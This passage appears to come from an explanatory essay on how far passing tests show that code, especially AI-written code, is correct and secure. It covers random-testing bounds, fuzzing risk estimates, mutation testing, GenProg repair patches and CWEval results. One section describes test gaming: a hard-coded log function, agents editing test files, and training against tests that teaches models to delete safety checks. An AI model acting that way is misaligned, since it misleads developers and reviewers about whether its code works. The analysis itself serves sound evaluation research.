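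A suite can therefore miss a flaw because it lacks either the right input or the right check, and the two causes are easy to confuse. Suppose a tool generates 300 random messages of 20 characters, using printable ASCII and the line break. About 19% of such messages contain a line break, so roughly 57 of the 300 will corrupt the log. If the test compares the file with the template, all 300 pass because the test lacks the right check. If it counts lines instead, it has an 88% chance of failing within the first ten messages. But counting lines will not reveal the flaw if the 300 messages come from ordinary users who never type a line break, because no input triggers it.

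In the C example, the crash check missed 180 vulnerable programs at the propagation step. The long name overwrote memory in those programs, but they didn't use the damaged part before the test ended. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a design flaw can produce a wrong output at once, or it can corrupt the program's internal state and affect later outputs. A tester can run the program for longer or inspect its state directly, though Staats and colleagues point out that each reduces the benefit of the other. AddressSanitizer, which Böhme (2018) mentions in *STADS* as a partner for fuzzers, takes the direct approach by detecting the memory error itself, so it would probably reject most of the 180 programs.

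### How functional tests can lower the risk anyway

Suppose nobody wrote any of the tests with an attacker in mind. A pass can still be good news about security in three ways.

The specification may include the security behaviour, as with a login page that must refuse wrong passwords, so that ordinary functional tests check it.

The flaw may also break something that ordinary users need. For example, a program might look up customers by pasting a surname between two apostrophes in a database command. An attacker can type an apostrophe to end the quotation early and then add their own command. But the surname "O'Brien" also ends the quotation early, which causes a syntax error. A tester who includes O'Brien only because customers have such names will therefore reject the vulnerable program. How much this helps depends on how often ordinary inputs trigger the same mistake as hostile ones. Some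 surnames contain apostrophes, but short log messages seldom contain line breaks.

Finally, one cause may affect both function and security, most obviously the author's skill. Suppose careful programmers write half of a collection of programs and careless programmers write the other half. Of the careful programmers' programs, 90% pass the tests and 20% are vulnerable. For the careless programmers, both figures are 60%. Within each group, vulnerable programs pass as often as the others. Overall, 40% of the programs are vulnerable, compared with 36% of those that pass. The rate is lower among passing programs only because careful programmers wrote more than half of them. A tester who already knew which group wrote each program would learn nothing about the flaw from a pass.

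In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) rejects this kind of inference, arguing that the quality of one part of a program predicts nothing about another part because programmers produce code under widely varying circumstances. That seems too strong, since the parts often share an author, a deadline and a reviewer. But the objection has force when one AI model writes every program, because only differences between tasks, prompts or runs, not between authors, can then link functional correctness with security. The link weakens further when an author adjusts code until it passes known tests.

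There is good evidence that separately written programs share causes of failure. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently, any two would have failed together on roughly one input in two million, but shared failures were far more common than that. Different people wrote the versions, so the cause was probably that some inputs were hard for everyone. But the experiment links functional failures only to each other, and an input that makes one kind of mistake likely need not make another kind likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on a second program as an oracle than for expecting working code to be secure.

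### What a clean run of random tests shows

Random testing can support a numerical claim about failures nobody anticipated, if the oracle would recognise them. Let θ be the probability that the program fails on an input drawn at random from ordinary use. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) gives the standard formula for the probability that *n* independent tests reveal at least one failure, 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. The program therefore passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ.

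To get a bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a program's failure rate is about 1%. A program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a program that fails more often would be less likely to pass. The 95% describes the method, which will wrongly accept a program with a failure rate above the bound at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this program's failure rate is below 1%, which would require a prior estimate, as in the Bayes calculation.

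Hamlet gives a similar figure, 45 tests without a failure for 90% confidence that a program succeeds at least 95% of the time, and complains that it "seems much too low". The formula doesn't include the program's size or the number of possible inputs because it bounds only how often failures occur. Even a very large program with thousands of mistakes can fail rarely.

The bound also depends on drawing the tests from the operational distribution, which is how often each input occurs in real use. Hamlet's example is a program that processes radar signals. Real signals have a structure that almost all randomly generated data lacks, so a tester who picks uniformly from all possible inputs may never try one that could occur in practice. Testing with recorded signals would solve that problem. But Hamlet doubts that sampling is appropriate for programs that are mostly special cases, where behaviour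 on one input has no bearing on behaviour on another.

This method cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli of NASA consider an aircraft system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one copy of the system would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

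Choosing tests systematically helps less than one would expect. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes and tries some from each. Their simulation, as Hamlet and Taylor describe it, used 25 or 50 classes with one test per class. Each class had a 2% chance of being almost entirely faulty (a failure rate above 98%) and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. The two methods were about equally good at finding a failure, and 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests.

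Hamlet and Taylor doubted the model and varied it in many ways, but they found that partition testing gained a clear advantage only when the tester concentrated on classes where failures were likely. An exploit test does this, since the tester picks a message with a line break because the program will probably mishandle it. But such tests do not resemble ordinary use, so the 1% bound does not apply to a program that passes 300 attack inputs chosen by the tester.

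### An attacker who chooses the input

The 3/*n* bound limits how often ordinary users will hit a failing input, but security usually depends on whether an attacker can find one. Suppose one genuine message in ten million contains a line break followed by text that looks like a log entry. A tester who draws 300 messages from real use has a 0.003% chance of including one. The tests pass, and the tester correctly concludes that fewer than 1% of genuine messages cause a failure. But an attacker can send such a message deliberately, and the log function will fail every time.

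*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) separates two assumptions that attackers violate. The talk is about machine-learning systems, but the reasoning applies to any program. Attackers deliberately use unusual inputs, so the inputs no longer come from the distribution that the tester sampled. They can also find one input that works and send it repeatedly, so successive inputs are no longer independent. Because of this second violation, the bound would not hold even if the tester's sample were perfectly representative.

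In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss the protocols that computers use to identify each other. They compare designing these protocols to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Ordinary reliability work, by contrast, assumes that the moment of failure is random. The protocols may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers still find mistakes in well-known ones years after publication.

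Testing inputs in proportion to how often they occur in use also leaves behind flaws that are useful to an attacker. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who repeatedly tested a program and repaired the bug behind each failure. The program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair, 0.26% after three, and 0.08% after six. The repairs removed the common failures first, and those that remained were rare in use. That rarity protects users who would trigger a failure only by accident, but it does little to stop an attacker who reads the code and works out which input to send.

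What if the attacker has no such insight and merely tries inputs at random? The 300 clean tests then offer some protection, but surprisingly little. Take a tester who begins with no opinion about θ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 300 clean tests, Bayes' rule puts the chance that another 300 will also be clean at 301/601, or about one half. An attacker who is only as persistent as the tester has an even chance of succeeding. (That starting point is pessimistic for a program that everyone expects to work, and a more favourable one would improve the odds.)

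Running far more tests helps against random attackers, but a low failure rate still doesn't mean there are no failures. According to Böhme, Google's OSS-Fuzz service generated about 10 trillion test inputs a day in 2018, across more than 50 projects. If a whole day's inputs went to the log function as random 20-character messages and a suitable oracle detected no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻¹³. Since there are about 4 × 10³⁹ such messages, more than 10²⁷ of them could still cause a failure.

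Hamlet distinguished "unlikely to fail in use" from "probably correct", and tried to estimate the latter without an operational distribution by treating tests as samples from all the ways the program can run. Hamlet and Taylor later corrected errors in the derivation. In the simplest case, the corrected formula is again (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is now the probability of drawing a failing execution in one of *N* trials, and the bound on *p* is still above zero. They also doubted that a tester could sample executions this way, because a tester can choose only inputs, and inputs make some executions common and others extremely hard to produce.

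A different approach is to measure security as engineers measure reliability, treating a breach as the counterpart of a system failure. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* explores this analogy but calls the work "somewhat tentative" and lists questions that researchers would have to answer before taking it further. One difficulty is that attackers choose their inputs, so a breach rate measured under one group of attackers may not hold for a more capable group.

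### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers have refined the random-testing bound. They estimate the probability that the next generated input will trigger a bug after a long run has found none, and call it the residual risk. Böhme borrowed the method from ecology. An ecologist who has sampled insects in a rainforest can use the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably others not yet seen. In fuzzing, an input corresponds to an insect, and a piece of code that the input runs corresponds to a species.

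The usual estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of code elements seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. In their illustration, four elements have been seen exactly once after 99 inputs, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input then enters a rarely used part of the program and runs about a thousand new elements in a row, which raises the estimate to 10.21.

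They therefore count the inputs that ran at least one such element. Only three of the 100 inputs did, so the new estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the new estimator's median error in predicting whether the next input would run new code was one fifth of the old one's. A tester who waited for the old estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one who used the new estimate.

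Overestimating the risk in this way wastes time but is at least cautious. Modern fuzzers can lead to underestimates because they keep inputs that reach new code and modify them to reach more, so the chance of finding something new can rise during a run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzers without this feedback substantially underestimate the risk for adaptive ones.

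*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical, concluding that 300 hours of fuzzing without finding a vulnerability provides little or no evidence about what remains. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. With vulnerabilities, it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and a program's outputs lack the independence the method requires.

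These objections are strong against any attempt to count the remaining vulnerabilities, but weaker against Böhme's estimate of the chance that the same fuzzer's next input will find something. A low estimate is a good reason to stop running that fuzzer, but an attacker may use a different fuzzer or another method.

The estimate also covers only what the oracle can detect. Böhme limits the guarantee to vulnerabilities that the analysis running alongside the fuzzer can identify. The log function has no branches, so every line has run twice by the second message. Because no element has then been seen exactly once, the estimated chance of finding anything new is zero. Yet 19% of random 20-character messages corrupt the log. A forged entry runs no new code, so the fuzzer can register it as a new event only if someone has supplied an oracle that recognises it.

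## Experiments on how much test suites miss

The worked example with C programs used assumed rates at which vulnerable and other programs pass a suite. Researchers have measured how often real suites miss ordinary bugs, where a program fails to do its job. This matters for security because studies of AI-written code usually call a program "functionally correct" once it has passed a suite, and then count the vulnerabilities among such programs. If some of those programs don't work, the count covers a mixture of working and broken programs.

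### Coverage and real bugs

To measure how many faults a test suite misses, a researcher needs programs with known faults. Mutation testing supplies them by making many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>=` in place of `==` or a deleted statement. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

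Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to test whether suites that run more of a program also catch more faults. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. When suites of all sizes were analyzed together, coverage appeared to predict effectiveness very well. The rank correlation between statement coverage and the share of mutants killed ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the suites identically.

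Most of that correlation came from suite size, since a suite with more tests both runs more code and catches more faults. Among suites with equal numbers of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was usually low to moderate. It was about zero for the date library Joda Time and between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

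The experiment can't show what the developers' full suite misses, however, because Inozemtseva and Holmes discarded every mutant that the full suite failed to kill, up to 35% of the total in one program. They did so because some mutants may behave exactly like the original program, so that no test could kill them, and identifying these by hand takes too long. Discarding every surviving mutant is reasonable for comparing parts of a suite with each other, but it gives the full suite a perfect score by definition.

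Test suites can miss real bugs even when they run the code that contains them. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and isolated each repair from any unrelated changes. They then compared the test suites before and after someone added a test for a bug. In 258 of 480 comparisons (54%), the old suite had passed despite already running every statement in the repaired part of the program that the new test ran.

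They also used three tools to generate tests automatically. The tools worked from the repaired version of each program, so two of them could record its correct outputs as the expected results, which is a better oracle than most testers have. Even so, the 35,141 generated suites together exposed only 198 of the 357 bugs, and about one suite in five exposed its bug. The third tool, JCrasher, looks only for crashes and found 2 bugs out of 350, which suggests that an implicit oracle reveals little about whether a program does its job.

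Mutants were a fair substitute for most of these bugs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the bug also killed a mutant that the rest of the suite had missed. For 17%, mostly wrong algorithms, Just and colleagues could think of no simple change that would imitate the bug. Imitating the rest would take better mutation tools. One of these remaining bugs bears directly on security, because the charting library JFreeChart inserted tooltip text into a web page without first encoding it as harmless HTML. The fix wrapped the text in a call to `htmlEscape`.

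This is the same omission as in `log_message`. Just and colleagues suggest a new kind of mutant that removes such calls, so that a suite that never checks the encoding would get a lower score. That would help in a program that already has the call, but `log_message` has no call to remove. The test with "hello" would also kill almost any mutant of `log_message`, since nearly every change to its two working lines alters the file. A high mutation score therefore shows that the tests detect changes to existing code, but it is little evidence that the code has the safeguards it needs.

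### Measuring the checks themselves

Test suites can run faulty code without failing, so Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, measure how much of the code a suite checks. They trace backwards through the run from each assertion to find every statement that contributed to the value being compared. Checked coverage is the share of statements that this tracing reaches.

In Jaxen, a library for searching XML documents, one test ran 83% of a parser's statements but did not check the parser's output, so its checked coverage was 0%. Across whole projects the gap was smaller but still large. For example, Jaxen's tests ran 97% of its statements and checked 63%, while the tests for Commons Lang, a popular collection of Java utilities, ran 99% and checked 73%.

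Adding a single assertion to the parser test, that the result is not null, raised checked coverage from 0% to 65%, even though nonsense output would also satisfy that assertion. Checked coverage measures whether a value reaches a check, regardless of how good the check is. The log test, for instance, has complete checked coverage because both working lines of `log_message` contribute to the file that its assertion reads. *State Field Coverage*, a 2025 paper proposing another measure of oracle quality, distinguishes oracles that are too weak from oracles that misrepresent what the developer intended. The template assertion that accepted the forged log entry is of the second kind.

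Schuler and Zeller also deleted every assertion from the test suites of seven projects, and the suites still killed 54% of the mutants they had killed before. About four fifths of those kills came from implicit checks, mostly the Java system stopping the program when it tried to use an object that did not exist. A good part of a high mutation score can therefore reflect crashes that any test would have detected, even without assertions.

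Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, isolated the effect of assertions more cleanly by keeping every test in a suite, so that the inputs stayed the same, and randomly removing different numbers of assertions. In all five Java programs they studied, the number of assertions left correlated strongly with the mutation score (0.93 to 0.98). Among suites that checked equal amounts of code, statement coverage was a poor predictor of how many mutants were killed among those that only assertions could kill, with rank correlations from 0.01 to 0.63.

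The kind of assertion matters as well as the number. When Zhang and Mesbah compared assertions written by developers with the same number generated by a tool, the generated ones killed hardly any mutants. The developers' assertions came from functional suites, so the experiment measures how well functional checks catch functional faults. It gives no reason to expect that adding more functional checks would reveal security flaws such as injection.

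### Automated program repair

The people who wrote the programs in these experiments had some idea of what the programs were for. Automated program repair, an older field than AI coding assistants, changes code without that understanding. A "generate and validate" repair tool takes a program with a bug and a suite in which at least one test fails, then tries thousands of small edits until one makes every test pass. The best-known such tool, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

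In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related tools. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the bug. Santos de Moura and colleagues make the same distinction when they call AI-written programs "functionally plausible".

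| Tool | Patches | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches were not even plausible. The tools had accepted them because of what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies, tests that check something easier than the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. The developers of the programming language PHP had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script on the copy of PHP it had just patched. If the patch broke PHP so badly that the script crashed, GenProg counted a pass. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible.

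Of the 181 plausible patches, only 12 were correct, and 90% did nothing but delete functionality. Many were repeat attempts at the same bug. Counting by bug, GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature and no other test used it, so removing the feature made the suite pass. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that can only delete functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many of each as any of the three tools it imitated.

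Some of the deleted code was there for security. One version of libtiff had a faulty check against integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The test suite included an input that the check wrongly rejected but none that would cause an overflow, so the tools removed the check. That reopened CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability that let remote attackers run their own code. In another program, the tools removed an overly strict check that had been preventing a buffer overflow.

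In Torabi Dashti and Basin's terms, the check enforced a prohibition, and the suite tested only obligations, which the extra behaviour could not violate. Two cases don't show how often a search for passing code introduces a vulnerability. But the mechanism isn't specific to GenProg, since any author, human or machine, can make the same edit when a safety check stops a test from passing.

Stronger tests ruled out GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

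Tools that used information beyond the test suite did better. Prophet, which learned from human-written patches, found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs. ClearView, which monitors a program in normal use and enforces the regularities it finds, patched 9 of 10 security vulnerabilities, and at least 4 of those patches were correct. A modern coding model is trained on a great deal of human code, which makes it more like Prophet than GenProg, so we should not expect 93% of its passing patches to be wrong.

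### AI-written patches and the people who maintain the code

SWE-bench Verified, long the most quoted test of coding models, has almost the same form as the repair experiments. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the model receives the code as it was before the repair and the users' description of the problem, then writes a patch. The benchmark then checks that one set of tests changes from failing to passing and that another set, which passed before, still passes.

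In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 patches by five AI models as if strangers had just submitted them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. They accepted 68%. Treating that figure as the best achievable score, METR found that the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

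Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke something else or had quality problems such as verbose code or ignored house style. A patch rejected for quality could still work, so the result doesn't show that half of all "functionally correct" AI code is broken. The models also had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An earlier comparison by METR used only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers and patches about thirty times as long, so comparing the two doesn't establish a trend.

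Still, some of the patches that passed the tests failed at the task itself. The maintainers' verdicts are also less informative about security, because their form had no separate category for it.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. This seems to have been rare in the projects METR studied. Among 27 problems where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. That figure covers only flaws in the tasks, so a much larger share of passing patches could still be unacceptable.

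According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that both contamination and test design now limit the benchmark. Contamination means that the problems or their solutions may have been in a model's training data. A model that has memorized the human repair will tend to produce a correct patch, so its passing patches may be better on the benchmark than on new work.

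### Why searching for a pass weakens it

Suppose a tool tackles equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with these chances for each attempt:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and passes | 90% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, but passes | 1% | 1% |

With one attempt per task, 98% of the passing programs are correct, because the hard tasks produce hardly any passes. If the tool can try up to 300 times and keeps the first program that passes, it gets a pass on 96% of the hard tasks, but only one in eleven of those passes is correct. Across all tasks, the share of passing programs that are correct drops to 55%. The drop comes from added passes on tasks that the tool can't do, while the suite and the meaning of a pass on any single task stay the same.

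GenProg was an extreme case. A later system could in principle have built correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches. When a system can't make a correct patch for a bug, every patch it finds that passes the tests is wrong, and searching longer finds more of these wrong patches.

Training against tests has a similar effect. In the simplest version, developers collect a model's passing programs and train it to produce more like them. On the hard tasks above, ten of every eleven programs collected would be wrong. The model could end up passing nearly every time while the same share of its passing programs were still wrong. It might also learn habits, such as deleting a check that makes a test fail, and repeat them on tasks where nobody runs the same tests.

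An author who can see the tests has a still shorter route. This function passes the original test for the log:

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write("[09:15] Received: hello\n")
```

Programmers call this special-casing, and it is the simplest way to game a test. A second message would expose it, but a longer list of special cases would pass both. The 3/*n* bound on the failure rate does not protect against this, because it assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests. A program that stores the answers to 300 known tests passes all 300 and can fail on everything else. An agent that can edit the test files can also interfere with the check that decides whether its code passes, as GenProg's PHP patches did by accident.

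Hidden tests prevent an author from copying the answers, but the search effect remains if the author can submit many attempts and learn which ones passed.

### What a mixed group does to a security rate

The special-cased log function also passes the exploit test, which only counts lines, so researchers who ran both tests would record the program as working and secure.

Suppose a study finds 100 programs that pass the functional suite, and 40 of them are vulnerable. The conditional vulnerability rate is 40%. Readers probably want to know the rate among programs that work correctly, security aside. If 10 of the 100 are broken despite passing, that rate depends on how many of those 10 are vulnerable. It is 33% (30 of 90) if all of them are and 44% (40 of 90) if none are. If 50 are broken, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, so we would learn almost nothing about working code from the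 study.

Broken programs that pass the tests can make working code look more or less secure than it is. A program that ignores its input, or lacks the feature an attacker would use, is broken but safe, so counting it lowers the measured vulnerability rate. A program that passes even though someone deleted an overflow check is broken and vulnerable, so counting it raises the rate. These errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose 40% of the working programs from each of two models are vulnerable. If half of one model's passing programs are broken but safe, and all of the other's work, the first model will have a measured rate of 20% and appear twice as safe.

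METR's "roughly half" is too broad for this calculation because it includes clumsy patches that work, which belong in the group. Only functional failures can distort the vulnerability rate. A researcher can get some idea of their effect by adding functional tests, discarding the programs that now fail and recalculating the rate. If 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable and the stronger suite removes 10, including 4 vulnerable ones, the rate is still 40%, so the broken programs it found had not distorted the result. If the rate changes a lot, the original figure partly reflected programs that nobody could have used.

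## Experiments on single functions with paired tests

Those 100 programs were hypothetical. To get real figures, researchers run a functional suite and a security test on every program and record both results. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built CWEval, a benchmark that does this for 119 small programming tasks. Two other teams have since used it to test whether newer AI models write more secure code than older ones.

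### Two verdicts on every program

The 119 tasks cover 31 types of weakness and five languages: C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each task, a model receives part of a source file with the function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The model then writes the rest of the function.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) illustrates the benchmark with a task that asks for a JavaScript function to store a user's value in an HTTP header. Headers are lines of information that a web server sends ahead of a page. An attacker who puts a line break in the value can add headers of their own, much as in log injection. This attack is called response splitting (CWE-113). The task description doesn't mention line breaks. Peng and colleagues kept every hint about security out of the prompts,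 even words such as "safe" in variable names, to imitate a user who isn't thinking about attackers.

CWEval's functional suite compares the program's outputs with expected values, and its security test checks whether the program can be exploited. For example, the security test runs the program with AddressSanitizer to catch memory errors, and sets a time limit to catch code that an attacker could stall. CWEval records the two results independently, so a program can pass both tests, only one or neither.

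Every task also comes with two reference programs. One passes the functional suite but fails the security test, which shows that a working program can have the weakness and that the security test detects it. The other passes both, which shows that a programmer can remove the weakness without breaking anything the functional suite checks. Together they rule out a security test that accepts or rejects every program. But both reference programs work, so they can't show what the security test does on programs that fail the functional suite.

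The functional suite excludes programs that are secure only because they do nothing, but this works only if the functional and security tests use the same tasks. The original evaluation of SafeCoder, a method that trains a model further on secure code, used different tasks for each. It found that SafeCoder made the model CodeLlama 7B much more secure with no loss of function. When Peng and colleagues ran both versions of the model on CWEval, 31% of the original model's programs worked, compared with 15% of the SafeCoder version's. The share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all. Ordinary programming tasks would not reveal this, because they seldom call for such code.

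### From verdicts to rates

Suppose a model writes *n* programs for task *i*. Of these, *pᵢ* pass the functional suite and *bᵢ* pass both the functional suite and the security test. CWEval's two measures are:

func@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *pᵢ*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

func-sec@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *bᵢ*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs chosen at random all fail. So func@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* programs passes the functional suite, and func-sec@*k* is the probability that at least one passes both tests. For *k* = 1, the formulas reduce to the averages of *pᵢ*/*n* and *bᵢ*/*n*.

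Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, derived two further measures:

functionality-security gap = func@*k* − func-sec@*k*

conditional vulnerability rate = (*p* − *b*) / *p*

In the second formula, *p* and *b* are totals over a group of tasks, such as all the tasks in one language.

Take a model that writes ten programs for each of two tasks:

| | Pass the functional suite | Pass both tests |
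|---|---|---|
| Task A | 8 | 2 |
| Task B | 6 | 6 |

Then func@1 is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 and func-sec@1 is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, so the gap is 0.3. Of the fourteen programs that pass the functional suite, six are vulnerable, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 6/14, or 43%. When a model writes the same number of programs for every task, this rate equals the gap at *k* = 1 divided by func@1 (here, 0.3/0.7).

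For *k* = 5, func@5 is 1, because neither task has five programs that fail the functional suite. On task A, the probability that five programs include one that passes both tests is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. On task B it is 1. So func-sec@5 is 0.89, and the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.11 although the programs are the same. A developer benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which of the five programs is secure, and they can't tell that from the functional suite.

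Suppose the developer asks for one program at a time and accepts the first that passes the functional suite. The accepted program will be vulnerable 75% of the time on task A and never on task B, an average of 37.5% across the two tasks. The conditional rate of 43% is higher because it gives equal weight to each passing program instead of each task, and task A has more passing programs.

### Successive versions of the same models

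Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. The 12 models each wrote ten programs per task, for a total of 14,280 programs. With ten attempts per task, the newest versions solved around 90% or more of the tasks. But the gap was still 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout.

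The paper describes the improvement in GPT and Claude as statistically significant but practically marginal, at about five points. That figure matches only the change from the first version of each family to the second. By the paper's own estimates, the gap narrowed by 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude between the first version and the fourth. "Not safer" is a fair description of Llama, whose gap did not change significantly, but a poor one of GPT and Claude.

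Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in October 2026. They tested 32 models from seven families: Google, OpenAI, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The last five publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. The study included three successive flagship models from each family and, where available, smaller and cheaper ones. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

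With a single attempt (*k* = 1), the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every family's newest flagship had a significantly smaller gap than its first at *k* = 1, *k* = 50 or both. This includes all five families with downloadable weights, so Llama's stagnation was not typical of such models.

Some findings depend on the number of attempts, *k*. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the middle flagship had a significantly wider gap than the first at *k* = 50, by 4 to 7 points, but not at *k* = 1. Single attempts were about as good as before, but on some tasks the middle models had apparently stopped producing any secure program, even in 50 attempts. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed this.

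A more recent model has a much smaller gap. In Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment, which gave no security instruction in the prompt, 84.7% of the programs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed CWEval's functional suite and 81.2% passed both the functional and security tests, a gap of 3.5 points. Part of the improvement may come from contamination, because CWEval's tasks and secure reference programs were public before most of these models appeared. Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could exaggerate progress between versions. But it can't explain the remaining weaknesses, because a model that had memorised the secure answers would not keep giving insecure ones.

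Cannavale and colleagues call their measured gap a lower bound because CWEval includes only a limited number of attacks, and some programs that pass would fail under others. Missed attacks do make the measured gap too small, but programs that pass the functional suite without working correctly can make it too large or too small.

### When the gap stays flat and the code improves

According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, Google's gap at *k* = 1 barely changed between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over the same period, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94. Here is what those figures mean for 100 programs from each model:

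| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 38 | 66 |
| Pass the functional suite but fail the security test | 31 | 28 |
| Fail the functional suite | 31 | 6 |
| Vulnerable share of programs that pass the functional suite | about 45% | about 30% |

The gap (second row) hardly changed, while the conditional vulnerability rate (last row) fell by a third. The percentages are approximate because they come from dividing rounded published figures. The newer model replaced most of the failures with programs that work and resist the attack.

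Both measures are correct, but they have different uses. A manager can use the gap to estimate how many vulnerable programs will pass the tests for every 100 requests, which is about 30 for either model. A developer about to use a program that has passed the tests needs the conditional rate, which is clearly better for the newer model. Google's models became more capable without a matching gain in security only when security is measured by the gap.

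The gap can also make a model look better than it is. SafeCoder's training cut CodeLlama's gap on CWEval from 17 points to 8, mainly because the model wrote half as many working programs after training. The conditional rate fell only from 55% to 52%.

A comparison between two Z.ai models has the same problem. GLM 4.7 Flash has almost the same gap as the larger GLM 4.7, but fewer of its programs pass the functional suite. A similar number of vulnerable programs among fewer passing ones would mean that a larger share of the passing programs is vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues instead take the result to mean that the smaller model is weaker overall "without being less secure in particular".

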